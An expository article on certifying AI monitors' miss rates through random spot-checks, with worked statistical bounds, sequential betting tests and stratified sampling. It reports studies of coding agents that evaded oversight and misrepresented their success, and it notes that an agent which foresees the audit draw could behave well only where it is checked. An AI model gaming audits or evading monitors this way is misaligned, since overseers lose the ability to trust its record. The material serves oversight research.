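# Certifying cheap oversight signals by random spot-checks against expensive ground truth

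## Cheap signals, expensive checks and what a certificate claims

Random spot-checking is a way to find out how often a cheap judgement is wrong when a trustworthy one is too expensive to make in every case. Election officials use it to confirm a machine count by reading some of the paper ballots, and manufacturers use it to decide whether to accept a batch of goods. It is also useful for AI oversight, much of which relies on a *cheap signal*: a score, flag or estimate that a computer can produce for every case but that may be wrong. There is usually also an *expensive check*, such as review by a human expert or a stronger model, or a direct experiment, whose result people treat as ground truth. A *spot-check* applies the expensive check to a random subset of the cases. Reviewers can then use the results to calculate a limit on the errors among all the cases, including those nobody examined,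 with a procedure whose chance of being wrong they can set in advance.

People settle for cheap signals mostly because there is too much material to check thoroughly. When METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated an attack by AI agents on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, it had over a thousand extremely long transcripts to read and delegated much of the work to what its report calls "often-unreliable AI agents". *How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) puts the cost of the analyses at roughly $400,000 in fees for running the models. Routine oversight faces the same problem. Using a language model to monitor an agent's actions is now common, according to *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), and *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) calls AI monitors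 the main oversight of the agents that developers run internally.

### A running example

Suppose an AI agent takes 1,000,000 actions, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. A weak monitor, meaning a model cheap enough to run on every action, flags 10,000 as suspicious. Human reviewers examine all 10,000 and find that 400 are bad. No human reviews the other 990,000.

The arrangement resembles what AI companies do in practice. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes a monitor model that reads transcripts of agents' work and human reviewers who judge what it flags. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) studied 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found misbehavior for such monitors to catch. Agents evaded oversight in severe ways in around 2% of sessions, and severely misrepresented their success in about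 as many.

Flagging more actions would catch more of the bad ones, but it would also give reviewers more to read. Hall and Thompson ran AI auditors over agent transcripts that humans had already labelled. With false alarms set at 5% of innocent transcripts, the strongest auditor caught nearly all the cheating on tests and around 80% of the cases where an agent hid its abilities. In the running example, a 5% false-alarm rate would send reviewers about 50,000 actions, five times as many as they read now.

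The *population* is the definite set or stream of cases that a claim covers and that the auditor draws from. For most of the questions below, it is the 990,000 unflagged actions in the example. The *sample* is the set of cases that the auditor draws and submits to the expensive check. A *miss* is a bad action that the monitor did not flag, and the *miss rate* is the share of unflagged actions that are bad (lawyers who search large document collections call it elusion). *Precision* is the share of flagged actions that are bad, here 400 out of 10,000, or 4%. *Recall* is the share of all bad actions that the monitor flags.

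The team knows only one quantity on that list, the precision. If the unflagged actions include 100 bad ones, the miss rate is 0.01% and recall is 80%. If they include 1,600, the miss rate is 0.16% and recall is 20%. Precision is 4% in both cases, so the team can't tell them apart without reviewing unflagged actions.

Published false-negative rates need careful reading because the term has more than one meaning. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which describes a classifier that approves or blocks a coding agent's actions in the user's place, uses it for the share of dangerous actions that the classifier lets through, which is one minus recall. Elsewhere, the term means the miss rate. With 100 misses in the running example, the same monitor has a false-negative rate of 20% in Anthropic's sense and 0.01% in the other, a difference of about two thousandfold.

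### Two other settings

Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of language models, face the same problem when they ask which components of a model produce a given behaviour. Their expensive check is a direct intervention: replace one component's activity with its value on a different prompt, run the model again, and measure how the output changes. In *AtP\**, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neuron positions in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla for a single 1,024-token prompt, and each would need its own run. The cheap signal is attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effects of all components at once. These estimates can be far off. In a small demonstration on GPT-2, Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, found that four components accounted for 80% of the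 total error. Intervening on the top-ranked components identifies false alarms but not misses, which are components with a large true effect and a small estimate. Kramár and colleagues therefore also intervene on random subsets of the remaining components.

The third setting is human review of a deployed product. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) audited Ash, a mental-health chatbot, to estimate how often a user shows signs of suicide risk or self-harm and the chatbot fails to offer crisis resources. Ash is made by Slingshot AI, which employs four of the paper's six authors. A language model acting as judge screened 20,000 randomly sampled conversations from September and December 2025. Clinicians then read the conversations that the judge had flagged and the product's own safety classifier had not, and they found three failures. Separately, blinded clinicians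 reviewed 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000. Six of the 600 involved suicide risk or self-harm, and the chatbot had offered crisis resources in all six. *Beyond Simulations* reports an upper limit of 0.50% on the failure rate, at 95% confidence, based on zero failures in 600. That limit would allow up to 100 failures in the 20,000 conversations, which contained at least the three that the clinicians found, none of them in the random sample.

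### What the probability refers to

The 0.50% limit is a *certificate*, a statement that a named quantity lies below (or above) a stated bound. The procedure that produces certificates may issue a false one with probability at most *delta*. The auditor chooses delta, which is 5% in the chatbot study. This probability is only over the random draw.

In the running example, suppose an auditor reviews a random sample of 3,000 of the 990,000 unflagged actions, finds none bad, and certifies that the miss rate is below 0.1%. For this certificate to be false, at least 990 of the unflagged actions must be bad, and the sample must have included none of them. If exactly 990 are bad, the chance of drawing such a sample is about 5%, and if more are bad, the chance is lower. So whatever the unflagged actions contain, the auditor had at most a 5% chance of issuing a false certificate.

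This reasoning treats the agent's actions as fixed and only the auditor's choice of which ones to check as random. Statisticians call this approach design-based. *Bayesian Analysis of Finite Populations under Simple Random Sampling* traces its foundations to a 1934 paper by Jerzy Neyman and notes that it makes no assumption about how the values in the population are distributed. *Design-Based Approach for Analysing Survey Data in Veterinary Research* gives a livestock example in which each animal's test result is fixed but unknown until someone tests the animal, and only the choice of animals is random. This is useful for AI oversight because the auditor need not assume that bad actions are independent accidents. The guarantee is the same if an adversary arranged them. *MERGE* (2024), a paper on election audits, explicitly requires the guarantee to hold for any pattern of falsified records,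 provided the adversary commits to the records before the sample is drawn.

Some newer methods assume more. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) treats incoming cases as independent draws from one fixed distribution and bounds the average of that distribution. The bound therefore extends past the cases already seen, for as long as the assumption holds. The method allows the language models that serve as judges to be biased or miscalibrated, but every case must have some chance of going to a human.

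Delta does not measure the agent's honesty, because a careless agent and a saboteur can have the same miss rate. It also isn't the probability that the next action is harmful. The next action was not in the population, and an average over 990,000 actions does not determine the probability for any single one.

A subtler mistake is to read delta as the probability that an issued certificate is false. Suppose an auditor tests 100 monitors once each in this way, and all of them have miss rates of 0.1% or a little more. Around five will pass by luck, and all five certificates will be false. The procedure still meets its guarantee, because it erred in about 5% of its uses. Calculating the probability that a particular certificate is true also requires knowing how common bad monitors were before testing, and the sample does not contain that information.

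In *Public Evidence from Secret Ballots*, Bernhard, Benaloh and colleagues (2017) write that an election audit supports the conclusion that either the reported winners are the ones a full hand count would show, or an event of probability no larger than the risk limit has occurred. They also describe a degenerate audit that meets the definition, in which auditors count every ballot by hand with probability 95% and otherwise accept the reported result. The chance of accepting a wrong result is at most 5%, but when nobody counts the ballots, the audit provides no evidence for the result. The guarantee applies to the procedure, so a reader judging the evidence behind a particular certificate needs to know how many cases the auditor examined and what the auditor found.

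### Benchmarks, confidence scores and deterrents

A benchmark score is also an error rate, but it is measured on cases that somebody selected. Anthropic reports that its classifier let through 17% of real dangerous actions, based on 52 cases. The company collected them from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set could not include a dangerous action that nobody noticed. A margin of error around the 17% would be valid only if the 52 cases were a random draw from all dangerous actions, which they are not. Similarly, GovAI points out that detection rates on synthetic attacks are informative only if the attacks resemble real ones. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags everything its employees flag, but GovAI argues that this shows little if employees notice only the obvious cases. Benchmarks are still useful because they can test for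 dangers that have not yet occurred in deployment, which no sample of real traffic can do.

A confidence score describes a single output, while a certificate describes a whole population. A model's confidence is *calibrated* if, for example, nine in ten of the answers to which it assigns 90% are right. If a monitor gives an action a 0.1% chance of being bad, how far that score can be trusted depends on the monitor's calibration. A certified miss rate below 0.1% applies to the population as a whole and doesn't identify which actions are bad. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that model confidence is often miscalibrated, and that auditors who concentrate on low-confidence outputs can under-count errors among the confident ones. It proposes using confidence only to sort outputs into groups before sampling, and estimating accuracy from human labels.

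Spot-checks can also deter misbehaviour, as ticket inspections do, if the system under review responds to the prospect of getting caught. Checks can certify without deterring, and they can deter without certifying. A secret sample drawn after the agent has finished can support a certificate but deters nothing. A handful of well-publicised checks with heavy consequences might change behaviour even if there are too few of them to certify anything of interest.

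### Five premises

Suppose someone reads the certificate from the running example, a miss rate below 0.1% with delta at 5%, and decides because of it to let the agent carry on. That decision depends on assumptions as well as arithmetic. Writers on election audits usually state such assumptions explicitly. For example, *New Algorithms and Applications for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2023) assumes that the paper ballots reflect what voters intended, that the auditors have a source of random bits, and that the total number of ballots is known. For AI systems, the argument from certificate to decision has five premises.

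1. The auditor drew the sample at random from the population in question. Size is no substitute. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* examined harm in sessions that a safety pipeline had already flagged, from accounts that had opted in to data use, and findings from such a set do not carry over to unflagged sessions or to other accounts. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* cautions in the same spirit that its comparisons between models are unreliable, because each model ran on a different, non-random part of the data.

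2. The system under review could not foresee or influence the draw. An agent that knew which 3,000 actions the auditor would pick could behave well in those and do as it liked in the other 987,000. Election auditors guard against this by throwing dice at a public meeting to seed the random selection.

3. The bounded quantity is the one that matters. The chatbot study bounds failures as a share of all conversations, most of which never touch on suicide or self-harm. Someone worried about users at risk would want the failure rate among those users, and for that the random sample offers six successes in six. Stamatis and colleagues give the 95% interval for another six-out-of-six result, their judge's detection rate, as 54.1% to 100%. By the same arithmetic, the sample alone cannot exclude that the chatbot fails more than four in ten of the users who most need it.

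4. The expensive check is right. In the definition that Bernhard and colleagues use, a "correct" election outcome is whatever a full manual count of the paper would show, and if the paper is unreliable the audit in general cannot detect it. Errors in the other direction also do damage. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026), which works out how many agent transcripts one must read to bound a violation rate, assumes that human review removes every false alarm. Without that assumption the required samples grow much larger, and the false-alarm rate sets a floor below which no bound can go.

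5. The population stays the same afterwards. An election audit can do without this premise, because the ballot box is closed. The agent goes on to its next million actions, perhaps with a new model underneath, new users or new tools, and the certificate covers none of them unless they resemble the old ones.

The following sections work out the smallest bound a sample of a given size can support, and they test each of these premises.

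## How much a random sample can prove

### After a clean sample

The simplest result an audit can have is a sample with nothing bad in it. Suppose a share p of the unflagged actions is bad. One random draw is clean with probability 1 − p, and n independent draws are all clean with probability (1 − p)^n, which shrinks as p grows. The auditor wants the rate u at which this probability has fallen to delta. Solving (1 − u)^n = delta gives

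u = 1 − delta^(1/n).

An auditor who certifies "below u" after n clean checks, and certifies nothing otherwise, therefore errs with probability at most delta.

Carter and Woolson (2004) derive the same formula in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* for small drug trials, where a few patients without side effects can look like proof of safety. Their example is cisplatin, a cancer drug that can permanently damage the hearing of up to 31% of patients at initial doses. If seven patients take a protective drug alongside it and all seven keep their hearing, the formula gives an upper bound of 28% on the rate of hearing damage at 90% confidence, only slightly below the original 31%.

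With delta at 5%, 300 clean checks bound the miss rate at 0.99%, and 3,000 bound it at 0.0998%. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so the bound is close to 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who report operations without complications, provided there were more than 30 patients. It is slightly conservative, giving 10% for 30 clean checks when the exact formula gives 9.5%. The same calculation gives the chatbot study's limit of 0.50% from no failures in 600 conversations.

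Lowering delta takes far fewer extra checks than lowering the bound. To certify a miss rate below 0.1%, an auditor needs 2,995 clean checks with delta at 5%, 4,603 at 1% and 6,905 at 0.1%. Cutting the risk of a false certificate fiftyfold therefore takes 2.3 times as many checks, while cutting the bound fiftyfold takes about fifty times as many. Certifying a rate below one bad action in a million, with delta at 5%, would take about three million clean checks, which is three times the number of actions the agent in the running example took. A later section deals with failures that rare.

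### When the sample contains failures

The *Clopper-Pearson bound* extends this reasoning to samples with failures. If an auditor finds k bad actions in n checks, the bound is the rate u at which a sample of n would contain k or fewer bad actions with probability exactly delta. When k = 0, this gives the formula above. For larger k there is no simple formula, but statistical software can compute u as a quantile of the beta distribution with parameters k + 1 and n − k.

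Two failures in 1,000 checks give an upper bound of 0.63%, about three times the observed rate of 0.2%. For a sample of 3,000, the bound is 0.10% with no failures, 0.16% with one, 0.21% with two and 0.26% with three. A sample of that size with even one failure therefore cannot show that the true rate is below a target of 0.1%, even though the observed rate is a third of the target.

Software often reports a two-sided interval, which splits delta between the upper and lower ends. For two failures in 1,000, the upper end of the two-sided 95% interval is 0.72%, while the one-sided bound is 0.63%. Both are correct, but someone who only worries about the miss rate being too high can put all of delta on the upper end. The chatbot study's 0.50% matches the one-sided formula. Its 54.1% for six detections out of six is the lower end of a two-sided interval, and the one-sided figure would be 60.7%.

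Clopper-Pearson suits a certificate because its coverage never falls below the stated level. Statisticians have often criticised it as too cautious, and Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, call it "wastefully conservative" unless the user requires that guarantee. After a clean sample, which is the case that matters most here, the bound is as low as it can be while keeping the guarantee, because if the true rate equals u, the chance of a clean sample is exactly delta.

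*Hoeffding's inequality* is a more general tool. It applies to any measurement that lies between 0 and 1, so an auditor can use it for severity scores as well as for yes-or-no verdicts. Its one-sided bound is the sample average plus a margin:

√(ln(1/delta) / 2n).

For two failures in 1,000 checks, Hoeffding's inequality gives a margin of 3.9 percentage points and an upper bound of 4.1%, more than six times the Clopper-Pearson figure. The margin depends only on n and delta, so it is the same whether the auditor found two failures or 500. It has to be wide enough for the worst case, in which half of the actions are bad and the results vary most from sample to sample. The variance of a yes-or-no outcome is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when half of the actions are bad and about 0.002 when 0.2% are, but Hoeffding's inequality does not use this roughly 125-fold difference.

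The relative gap also widens with more data, because Hoeffding's margin shrinks in proportion to 1/√n and the zero-failure bound in proportion to 1/n. To certify a miss rate below 0.1% by Hoeffding's inequality, an auditor would need about 1.5 million clean checks, but there are only 990,000 unflagged actions.

In *Cut Costs, Not Accuracy*, Zeighami, Shankar and Parameswaran (2025) ran into this problem when they used an expensive language model to check a cheap one's labels. In one comparison, they took 50 labelled records above each candidate confidence threshold and allowed a 10% chance of error. Hoeffding's margin is then 15 percentage points, so even 50 correct labels out of 50 could not establish a precision of at least 90%. The zero-failure formula would establish a precision of at least 95.5% from the same labels.

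Clopper-Pearson applies only to yes-or-no verdicts. For other measurements, the auditor can still get a tighter bound than Hoeffding's by using a *Bernstein* bound, which takes the variance into account. *Concentration inequalities for sampling without replacement* (2013) notes that Bernstein bounds are typically tighter when the variance is small, because the range of the measurements then affects only the minor terms.

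### Bounds that hold only for large samples

Most introductory textbooks use an interval based on the central limit theorem, which says that the average of a large sample is approximately normally distributed. The 95% interval is the observed failure rate r plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, where the standard error is √(r(1 − r)/n) for n checks. If there are no failures, r and the standard error are both zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which would imply that ten clean checks prove the monitor never misses anything.

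Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured how often such intervals contain the true value in simulated evaluations of language models. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained the true value 92.5% of the time. This small shortfall may not carry over to audits of rare failures, because the simulation drew true success rates evenly between 0 and 1, and few of them were near the rates that matter in such audits.

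For rare events the shortfall can be much larger, and it does not shrink steadily as the sample grows. Brown and colleagues calculated coverage at each sample size for a true rate of 0.5%, typical of defects in manufacturing. The nominal 95% interval contained the true rate 94.5% of the time with 591 checks but only 79.2% of the time with 592. Coverage drops because a sample with exactly one failure has an upper limit of about 2.96/n, which falls just below 0.5% at n = 592. About 15% of all samples contain exactly one failure, and their intervals all miss the true rate once the extra check is added. Nearly all the errors at 592 are of the dangerous kind, in which the interval lies entirely below the true rate.

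The same thing happens in the running example. Suppose an auditor checks 3,000 unflagged actions, finds one bad, and uses the one-sided textbook bound, which is the observed rate plus 1.645 standard errors. That bound is 0.088%, so the auditor certifies a miss rate below 0.1%. The Clopper-Pearson bound for the same sample is 0.16%. If the true miss rate is exactly 0.1%, a sample of 3,000 contains at most one bad action about 20% of the time. The textbook bound passes the monitor in every such case, so the certificate's real delta is about 20%, not the stated 5%.

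*The cost of using exact confidence intervals for a binomial proportion* (2013) follows the usual statistical definition of an *exact* method as one that has at least the stated coverage whatever the true rate. An approximate method may have less. Clopper-Pearson is exact in this sense for yes-or-no verdicts. Hoeffding's inequality also holds at every sample size, although it is loose. The textbook and Wilson intervals are approximate. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson over Clopper-Pearson because it is narrower and its average coverage is close to the stated level.

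That advice is sensible for comparing models on a benchmark but riskier for a certificate, though the Wilson interval does much better than the textbook one. After 3,000 clean checks, the Wilson interval's one-sided bound is 0.090%. If the true rate is exactly that, a sample of this size will be clean 6.7% of the time instead of 5%. The exact bound is only 0.01 percentage points higher, so there is little reason to give up its guarantee.

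Approximate bounds can also fail badly inside a larger procedure. Zeighami and colleagues tested SUPG, an earlier system that relies on the central limit theorem to decide when a cheap model's labels are good enough. They set the acceptable probability of missing the quality target at 10%, but in some cases SUPG missed the target more than 75% of the time.

### The size of the population

The formulas so far treat the draws as independent, but auditors do not check the same action twice. If M of N unflagged actions are bad, the chance that the first draw is clean is (N − M)/N. If it is clean, the chance that the second is too is (N − M − 1)/(N − 1). Multiplying n such factors gives the chance that all n draws are clean. This probability comes from the *hypergeometric* distribution, which gives an exact bound on the number of bad actions in a finite population.

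In the running example it changes almost nothing. After 3,000 clean checks, the hypergeometric bound allows at most 986 bad actions among the 990,000, and the simpler formula allows 988. Removing 3,000 clean actions from 990,000 barely alters the share of bad ones among the rest, so each draw faces nearly the same odds as the one before. Had the agent taken a thousand times as many actions, the auditor would need only about five more checks. With delta at 5%, these are the clean checks needed to certify a miss rate below 0.1%:

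| Unflagged actions | Clean checks needed |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 950 |
| 10,000 | about 2,590 |
| 100,000 | about 2,950 |
| 990,000 | about 2,990 |
| 1 billion | about 2,995 |

Population size matters only at the top of the table, where the sample is a large part of the population. With 1,000 actions, a single bad one makes the miss rate 0.1%, so the sample must be large enough to have a 95% chance of including that action.

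After a clean sample, the hypergeometric bound is never worse than the independent-draw bound, so it is safe to ignore the population's size. For samples that contain failures, *Hypergeometric Distribution Revisited* (2024) estimates the number of bad cases as N times the observed failure rate and gives formulas for the margin of error. *Optimal and fast confidence intervals for hypergeometric successes* (Bartroff, Lorden and Wang, 2021) provides exact intervals for the number of bad cases, with the smallest possible average size. Hoeffding's bound also holds unchanged for draws without replacement.

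What counts as one draw makes a much bigger difference. Suppose the auditor draws 30 of the agent's sessions at random and reads all 100 actions in each. Even if all 3,000 actions are clean, the sample contains only 30 random draws. The result bounds the share of sessions containing any bad action at 9.5%, and if bad actions cluster in a few sessions, the miss rate among actions could be nearly as high. Bowyer and colleagues found a similar problem in benchmarks that ask several questions about the same passage of text. In small samples, even with the standard correction for clusters, the confidence intervals contained the true value less often than stated.

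### Stopping when the result looks good

All these bounds assume that the auditor fixed the sample size in advance, but an auditor who narrowly misses a certificate will be tempted to check a few more cases.

Suppose an auditor wants to show that the miss rate is below 0.1% and plans 2,995 checks, but one of them finds a bad action. With one bad action, the Clopper-Pearson bound drops below 0.1% at about 4,740 checks, so the auditor continues to that number. If a second bad action appears on the way, the new goal is about 6,290 checks. Each bound has a delta of 5%, but the auditor stops at the first pass and continues after each failure to pass, so a bad monitor has several chances to pass and its overall chance of passing can exceed 5%.

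If a monitor's miss rate is exactly 0.1%, any certificate of "below 0.1%" is false. An auditor who never extends the sample issues one 5% of the time. Allowing one extension raises this to 7.6%, two to 9.4% and three to 10.8%. An auditor willing to go on to about 10,500 checks issues a false certificate about 13% of the time. An auditor who had an endless supply of cases and kept extending the sample would be certain to issue one eventually. Throwing away a disappointing sample and drawing a new one is worse. Five attempts have a 23% chance of producing a false certificate, and ten have a 40% chance.

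This can happen without bad faith. The effect is the same if a dashboard recalculates the bound every evening and a manager approves the agent on the first evening the bound is low enough.

One remedy is to set the number of looks beforehand and divide delta among them. Five looks at 1% each keep the total at or below 5%. However, a clean sample must now reach 4,603 checks instead of 2,995, and the auditor must still follow a fixed schedule.

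### Betting against a claimed miss rate

*Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020) removes the schedule. The auditor bets imaginary money against a claimed failure rate and rejects the claim after winning enough.

The auditor begins with a wealth of 1. Before each check, the auditor chooses a stake, written λ. The check then gives a result X, which is 1 for a bad action and 0 for a clean one, and the auditor's wealth is multiplied by

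1 + λ(X − m),

where m is the claimed rate. To bet that the true rate is lower than m, the auditor picks a negative λ, so that wealth grows with each clean check and shrinks with each bad one. The stake may depend on all earlier results but not on the coming one. It also has a limit, −1/(1 − m), at which the auditor is betting everything and one bad action would bring wealth to zero. Wealth can never go below zero.

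If the claimed rate is correct, X equals m on average and the bet is fair, so no choice of stakes can make wealth grow on average. If the true rate is higher than m, wealth tends to fall. The auditor can expect to profit only if the true rate is lower than m. When wealth reaches 1/delta, which is 20 for a delta of 5%, the auditor rejects the claim and certifies that the rate is below m.

A crude claim makes the arithmetic easy. Let m be 0.5, the claim that half of the unflagged actions are bad, and let λ be −1 throughout. This amounts to staking half of one's wealth at even odds. A clean check multiplies wealth by 1.5 and a bad one by 0.5. Suppose the third action drawn is bad and all the others are clean:

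| Check | Result | Wealth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | clean | 1.50 |
| 2 | clean | 2.25 |
| 3 | bad | 1.13 |
| 4 | clean | 1.69 |
| 5 | clean | 2.53 |
| 6 | clean | 3.80 |
| 7 | clean | 5.70 |
| 8 | clean | 8.54 |
| 9 | clean | 12.81 |
| 10 | clean | 19.22 |
| 11 | clean | 28.83 |

After ten checks, the auditor's wealth is just short of 20, so the auditor can't certify anything. After the eleventh, it passes 20, and the auditor certifies that fewer than half of the actions are bad. The auditor did not have to choose 11 in advance, and could have stopped earlier without a certificate or carried on after a worse start.

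To see why peeking does no harm, suppose 1,000 auditors each start with one dollar, bet against a true claim, and stop on reaching 20 dollars. The game is fair, so their combined wealth averages 1,000 dollars however long they play. Since no auditor can go into debt, on average at most 50 can ever reach 20 dollars, because 51 would need at least 1,020 dollars between them. The chance of *ever* reaching 20 dollars against a true claim is therefore at most 1 in 20, no matter when or how often the auditor looks. The general result is Ville's inequality, from 1939, which limits the chance of error over the whole audit, whereas a fixed-sample bound limits it only at one chosen moment.

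The zero-failure formula is a special case in which the auditor bets all their wealth on each check. Each clean check multiplies that wealth by 1/(1 − m), so after n clean checks it has reached 1/delta exactly when (1 − m)^n has fallen to delta. An auditor who will certify only on a spotless record can therefore look at the results as often as they like, but the first bad action ends the audit because it leaves them with nothing to bet.

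Smaller stakes make it possible to recover from a failure, at the cost of slower growth. For a target of 0.1% and a delta of 5%, these are the total checks needed, to the nearest hundred:

| Bad actions found | Clopper-Pearson, size fixed in advance | Betting 80% of wealth | Betting 50% of wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 3,700 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 4,700 | 5,800 | 7,400 |
| 2 | 6,300 | 7,800 | 8,800 |
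| 3 | 7,800 | 9,800 | 10,100 |

An auditor using Clopper-Pearson has to choose one row before starting and loses the certificate if the sample contains more failures than that row allows. An auditor who bets 80% can move down the column as failures turn up, but needs about a quarter more checks in each row. Clopper-Pearson is the better choice if the budget for reviewers is fixed and nobody will look at the results until the end. Its figures are not valid for continuous monitoring, where somebody is always looking at the results.

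The auditor need not settle on one claimed rate either. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas run a separate game for every possible rate m on the same data and keep the rates for which the wealth has not yet reached 1/delta. The result is a *confidence sequence*, a range that the auditor updates after every check. With probability at least 1 − delta, all of these ranges contain the true rate. In the example above, if the auditor again stakes half the wealth in each game, the upper end of the range after 11 checks is 47%. Clopper-Pearson gives an upper end of 36% for one failure in a sample whose size was fixed in advance at 11.

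The main practical difficulty is choosing good stakes. Poor stakes can delay the certificate a long time, but they never invalidate it. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas recommend raising the stake when the results so far have varied little, and capping it at a half or three quarters of the maximum so that no single result is ruinous. In their simulations, this gave much narrower intervals than Hoeffding's for low-variance data. The method also works for scores between 0 and 1, where Clopper-Pearson does not apply.

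For a finite population, the failure rate that the claim implies for the unchecked actions changes as the audit proceeds. If the claim is that 10 of 10,000 actions are bad and the first 5,000 checks are clean, all 10 would have to be among the remaining 5,000. The rate to bet against has then doubled from 0.1% to 0.2%, and so has the payoff for the next clean check. Drawing the actions in random order is enough to make these bets fair. For an open-ended stream of new actions, the auditor must also assume that the average failure rate of the next case, given everything seen so far, stays the same. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show that the guarantee then holds even if an adversary varies everything else from round to round after seeing the bets.

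Zeighami and colleagues replaced Hoeffding's inequality with this betting test in their system for checking a cheap model against an expensive one. The system avoided up to 86% more calls to the expensive model than SUPG did, and its guarantee, unlike SUPG's, holds at any sample size. The betting test accounts for only part of that saving, because the system also uses the cheap model's confidence to choose which records to check.

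## Which cases to check, and how to use the cheap signal in the estimate

An auditor who draws unflagged actions with equal probability ignores the monitor's scores, although an action that scored just below the flagging threshold is probably more likely to be bad than one that scored near zero. The auditor can use the scores to choose which actions to check and to make the estimate more precise afterwards. Neither use requires trusting the scores, because the guarantee comes from the auditor's own random draw. A useless score makes the estimate less precise or requires more checks, but it does not bias the result.

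### Sampling within groups

*Stratified sampling* divides the population into groups, draws a separate random sample from each, and averages the groups' observed failure rates in proportion to their sizes. If a group makes up a share w of the population, has a failure rate p and receives n checks, it adds about

w² p(1 − p) / n

to the variance of the estimate. The standard error is the square root of the total.

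*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* groups cases by language models' stated confidence. The estimate is right on average no matter how badly calibrated that confidence is, because the auditor knows each group's exact size and samples at random within it.

Suppose the 990,000 unflagged actions in the running example include 90,000 with fairly high scores, of which 1% are bad, and 900,000 with low scores, of which 0.01% are bad. The overall miss rate is then 0.1%. *Proportional allocation* gives each group checks in proportion to its size. *Neyman allocation* minimises the standard error by giving each group checks in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its results, w√(p(1 − p)).

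| How the auditor spends 3,000 checks | High-score group | Low-score group | Standard error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No groups | left to chance | left to chance | 0.058 |
| Proportional | 273 | 2,727 | 0.057 |
| Neyman | 1,496 | 1,504 | 0.033 |

Without groups, the auditor would need about 9,100 checks to match the Neyman figure. Proportional allocation barely helps. The high-score group contains 900 of the 990 bad actions, and the auditor will find only two or three of them with 273 checks there.

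The choice between proportional and Neyman allocation matters much less when failures are common. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* simulated audits of GPT-5.5's answers to 8,000 multiple-choice questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, grouping the answers by the model's stated confidence and repeating each audit 5,000 times. With 200 human labels, the typical error was 4.56 percentage points when every group received the same number of labels, 2.46 under proportional allocation and 2.41 under Neyman allocation. The equal split did badly because most answers were in the highest confidence group, but most labels went to the other groups. By the ordinary formula, 200 labels drawn without groups would have given an error of about 2.8 points, so the equal split was worse than ignoring the confidence scores.

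Neyman allocation added little there because the standard deviation hardly varies between groups with sizeable failure rates: it is 0.3 for a group that is wrong 10% of the time and 0.5 for one that is wrong half the time. In the running example, however, the standard deviation is ten times larger in the high-score group than in the low-score group.

The study also used the true failure rates to calculate its Neyman figure, and an auditor does not have those rates. Auditors usually estimate them from a small pilot sample, but if failures are rare, the pilot may contain none, and the auditor still has to guess the rates.

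A wrong guess does not bias the estimate, but a certificate has to allow for the worst case. Suppose the auditor follows the Neyman split and none of the 3,000 checks finds a bad action. The low-score group received only 1,504 of those checks, so it could contain about 1,800 bad actions that the checks plausibly missed. The auditor can therefore certify only that the miss rate is below 0.18%, whereas 3,000 clean checks spread evenly over all the unflagged actions would support 0.10%. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* finds the same conflict in its formulas, where Neyman allocation minimises the variance but proportional allocation gives the tightest Hoeffding bound. Auditors should concentrate checks where the score suggests bad actions are more likely if they want the best estimate, and spread them evenly if they need protection against a misleading score.

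### Unequal chances

The auditor can also give each action its own inclusion probability, such as a 2% chance of a check for high-scoring actions and 0.2% for low-scoring ones. The sample then contains too many suspicious actions, so the auditor corrects for this with *inverse-probability weighting*, counting each checked action as one divided by its inclusion probability. A bad action with a 2% chance of a check counts as 50 bad actions if the auditor draws it and as none otherwise, so on average it counts as one. Adding up the weights of the bad actions and dividing by the size of the population gives an unbiased estimate of the miss rate.

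Weighting cannot correct for actions with an inclusion probability of zero. The auditor can never draw them, so the estimate describes only the other actions. If the auditor assumes that all actions below some score are fine and excludes them, the estimate will miss any bad ones among them, however large the sample is.

Very small probabilities cause a different problem, because a bad action with inclusion probability π adds (1 − π)/π to the variance of the estimated number of bad actions. If π is 1 in 10,000, almost every audit will leave the action out, and the rare audit that includes it will count it as 10,000 bad actions. In the running example, that alone adds one percentage point to the estimated miss rate, ten times the 0.1% that the auditor hoped to certify. Gao and colleagues therefore set a fixed minimum probability of human review for every case. Their method also sets each probability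 before anyone sees the human label, then uses a random number to decide whether the case goes to a reviewer. The weights are correct only if the auditor knows the probabilities and samples according to them.

Reviewing only the most suspicious cases sets the inclusion probability to one above a cutoff and zero below it. It is a good way to find failures. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Is Not Review Value*, tested it on 720 answers to financial and scientific questions, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. With capacity to review 20% of the answers, random review left 80% of the wrong ones unread, and reviewing the most suspicious first left 60.5%. The lowest possible figure was 60%, because 360 answers were wrong and only 144 could be reviewed.

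The same result shows why such a review cannot be used to estimate the overall error rate. About 142 of the 144 reviewed answers (99%) were wrong, compared with 50% of all answers. About 38% of the unreviewed answers were wrong, but reviewers could have found the same 142 errors whether the unreviewed answers contained no errors or several hundred.

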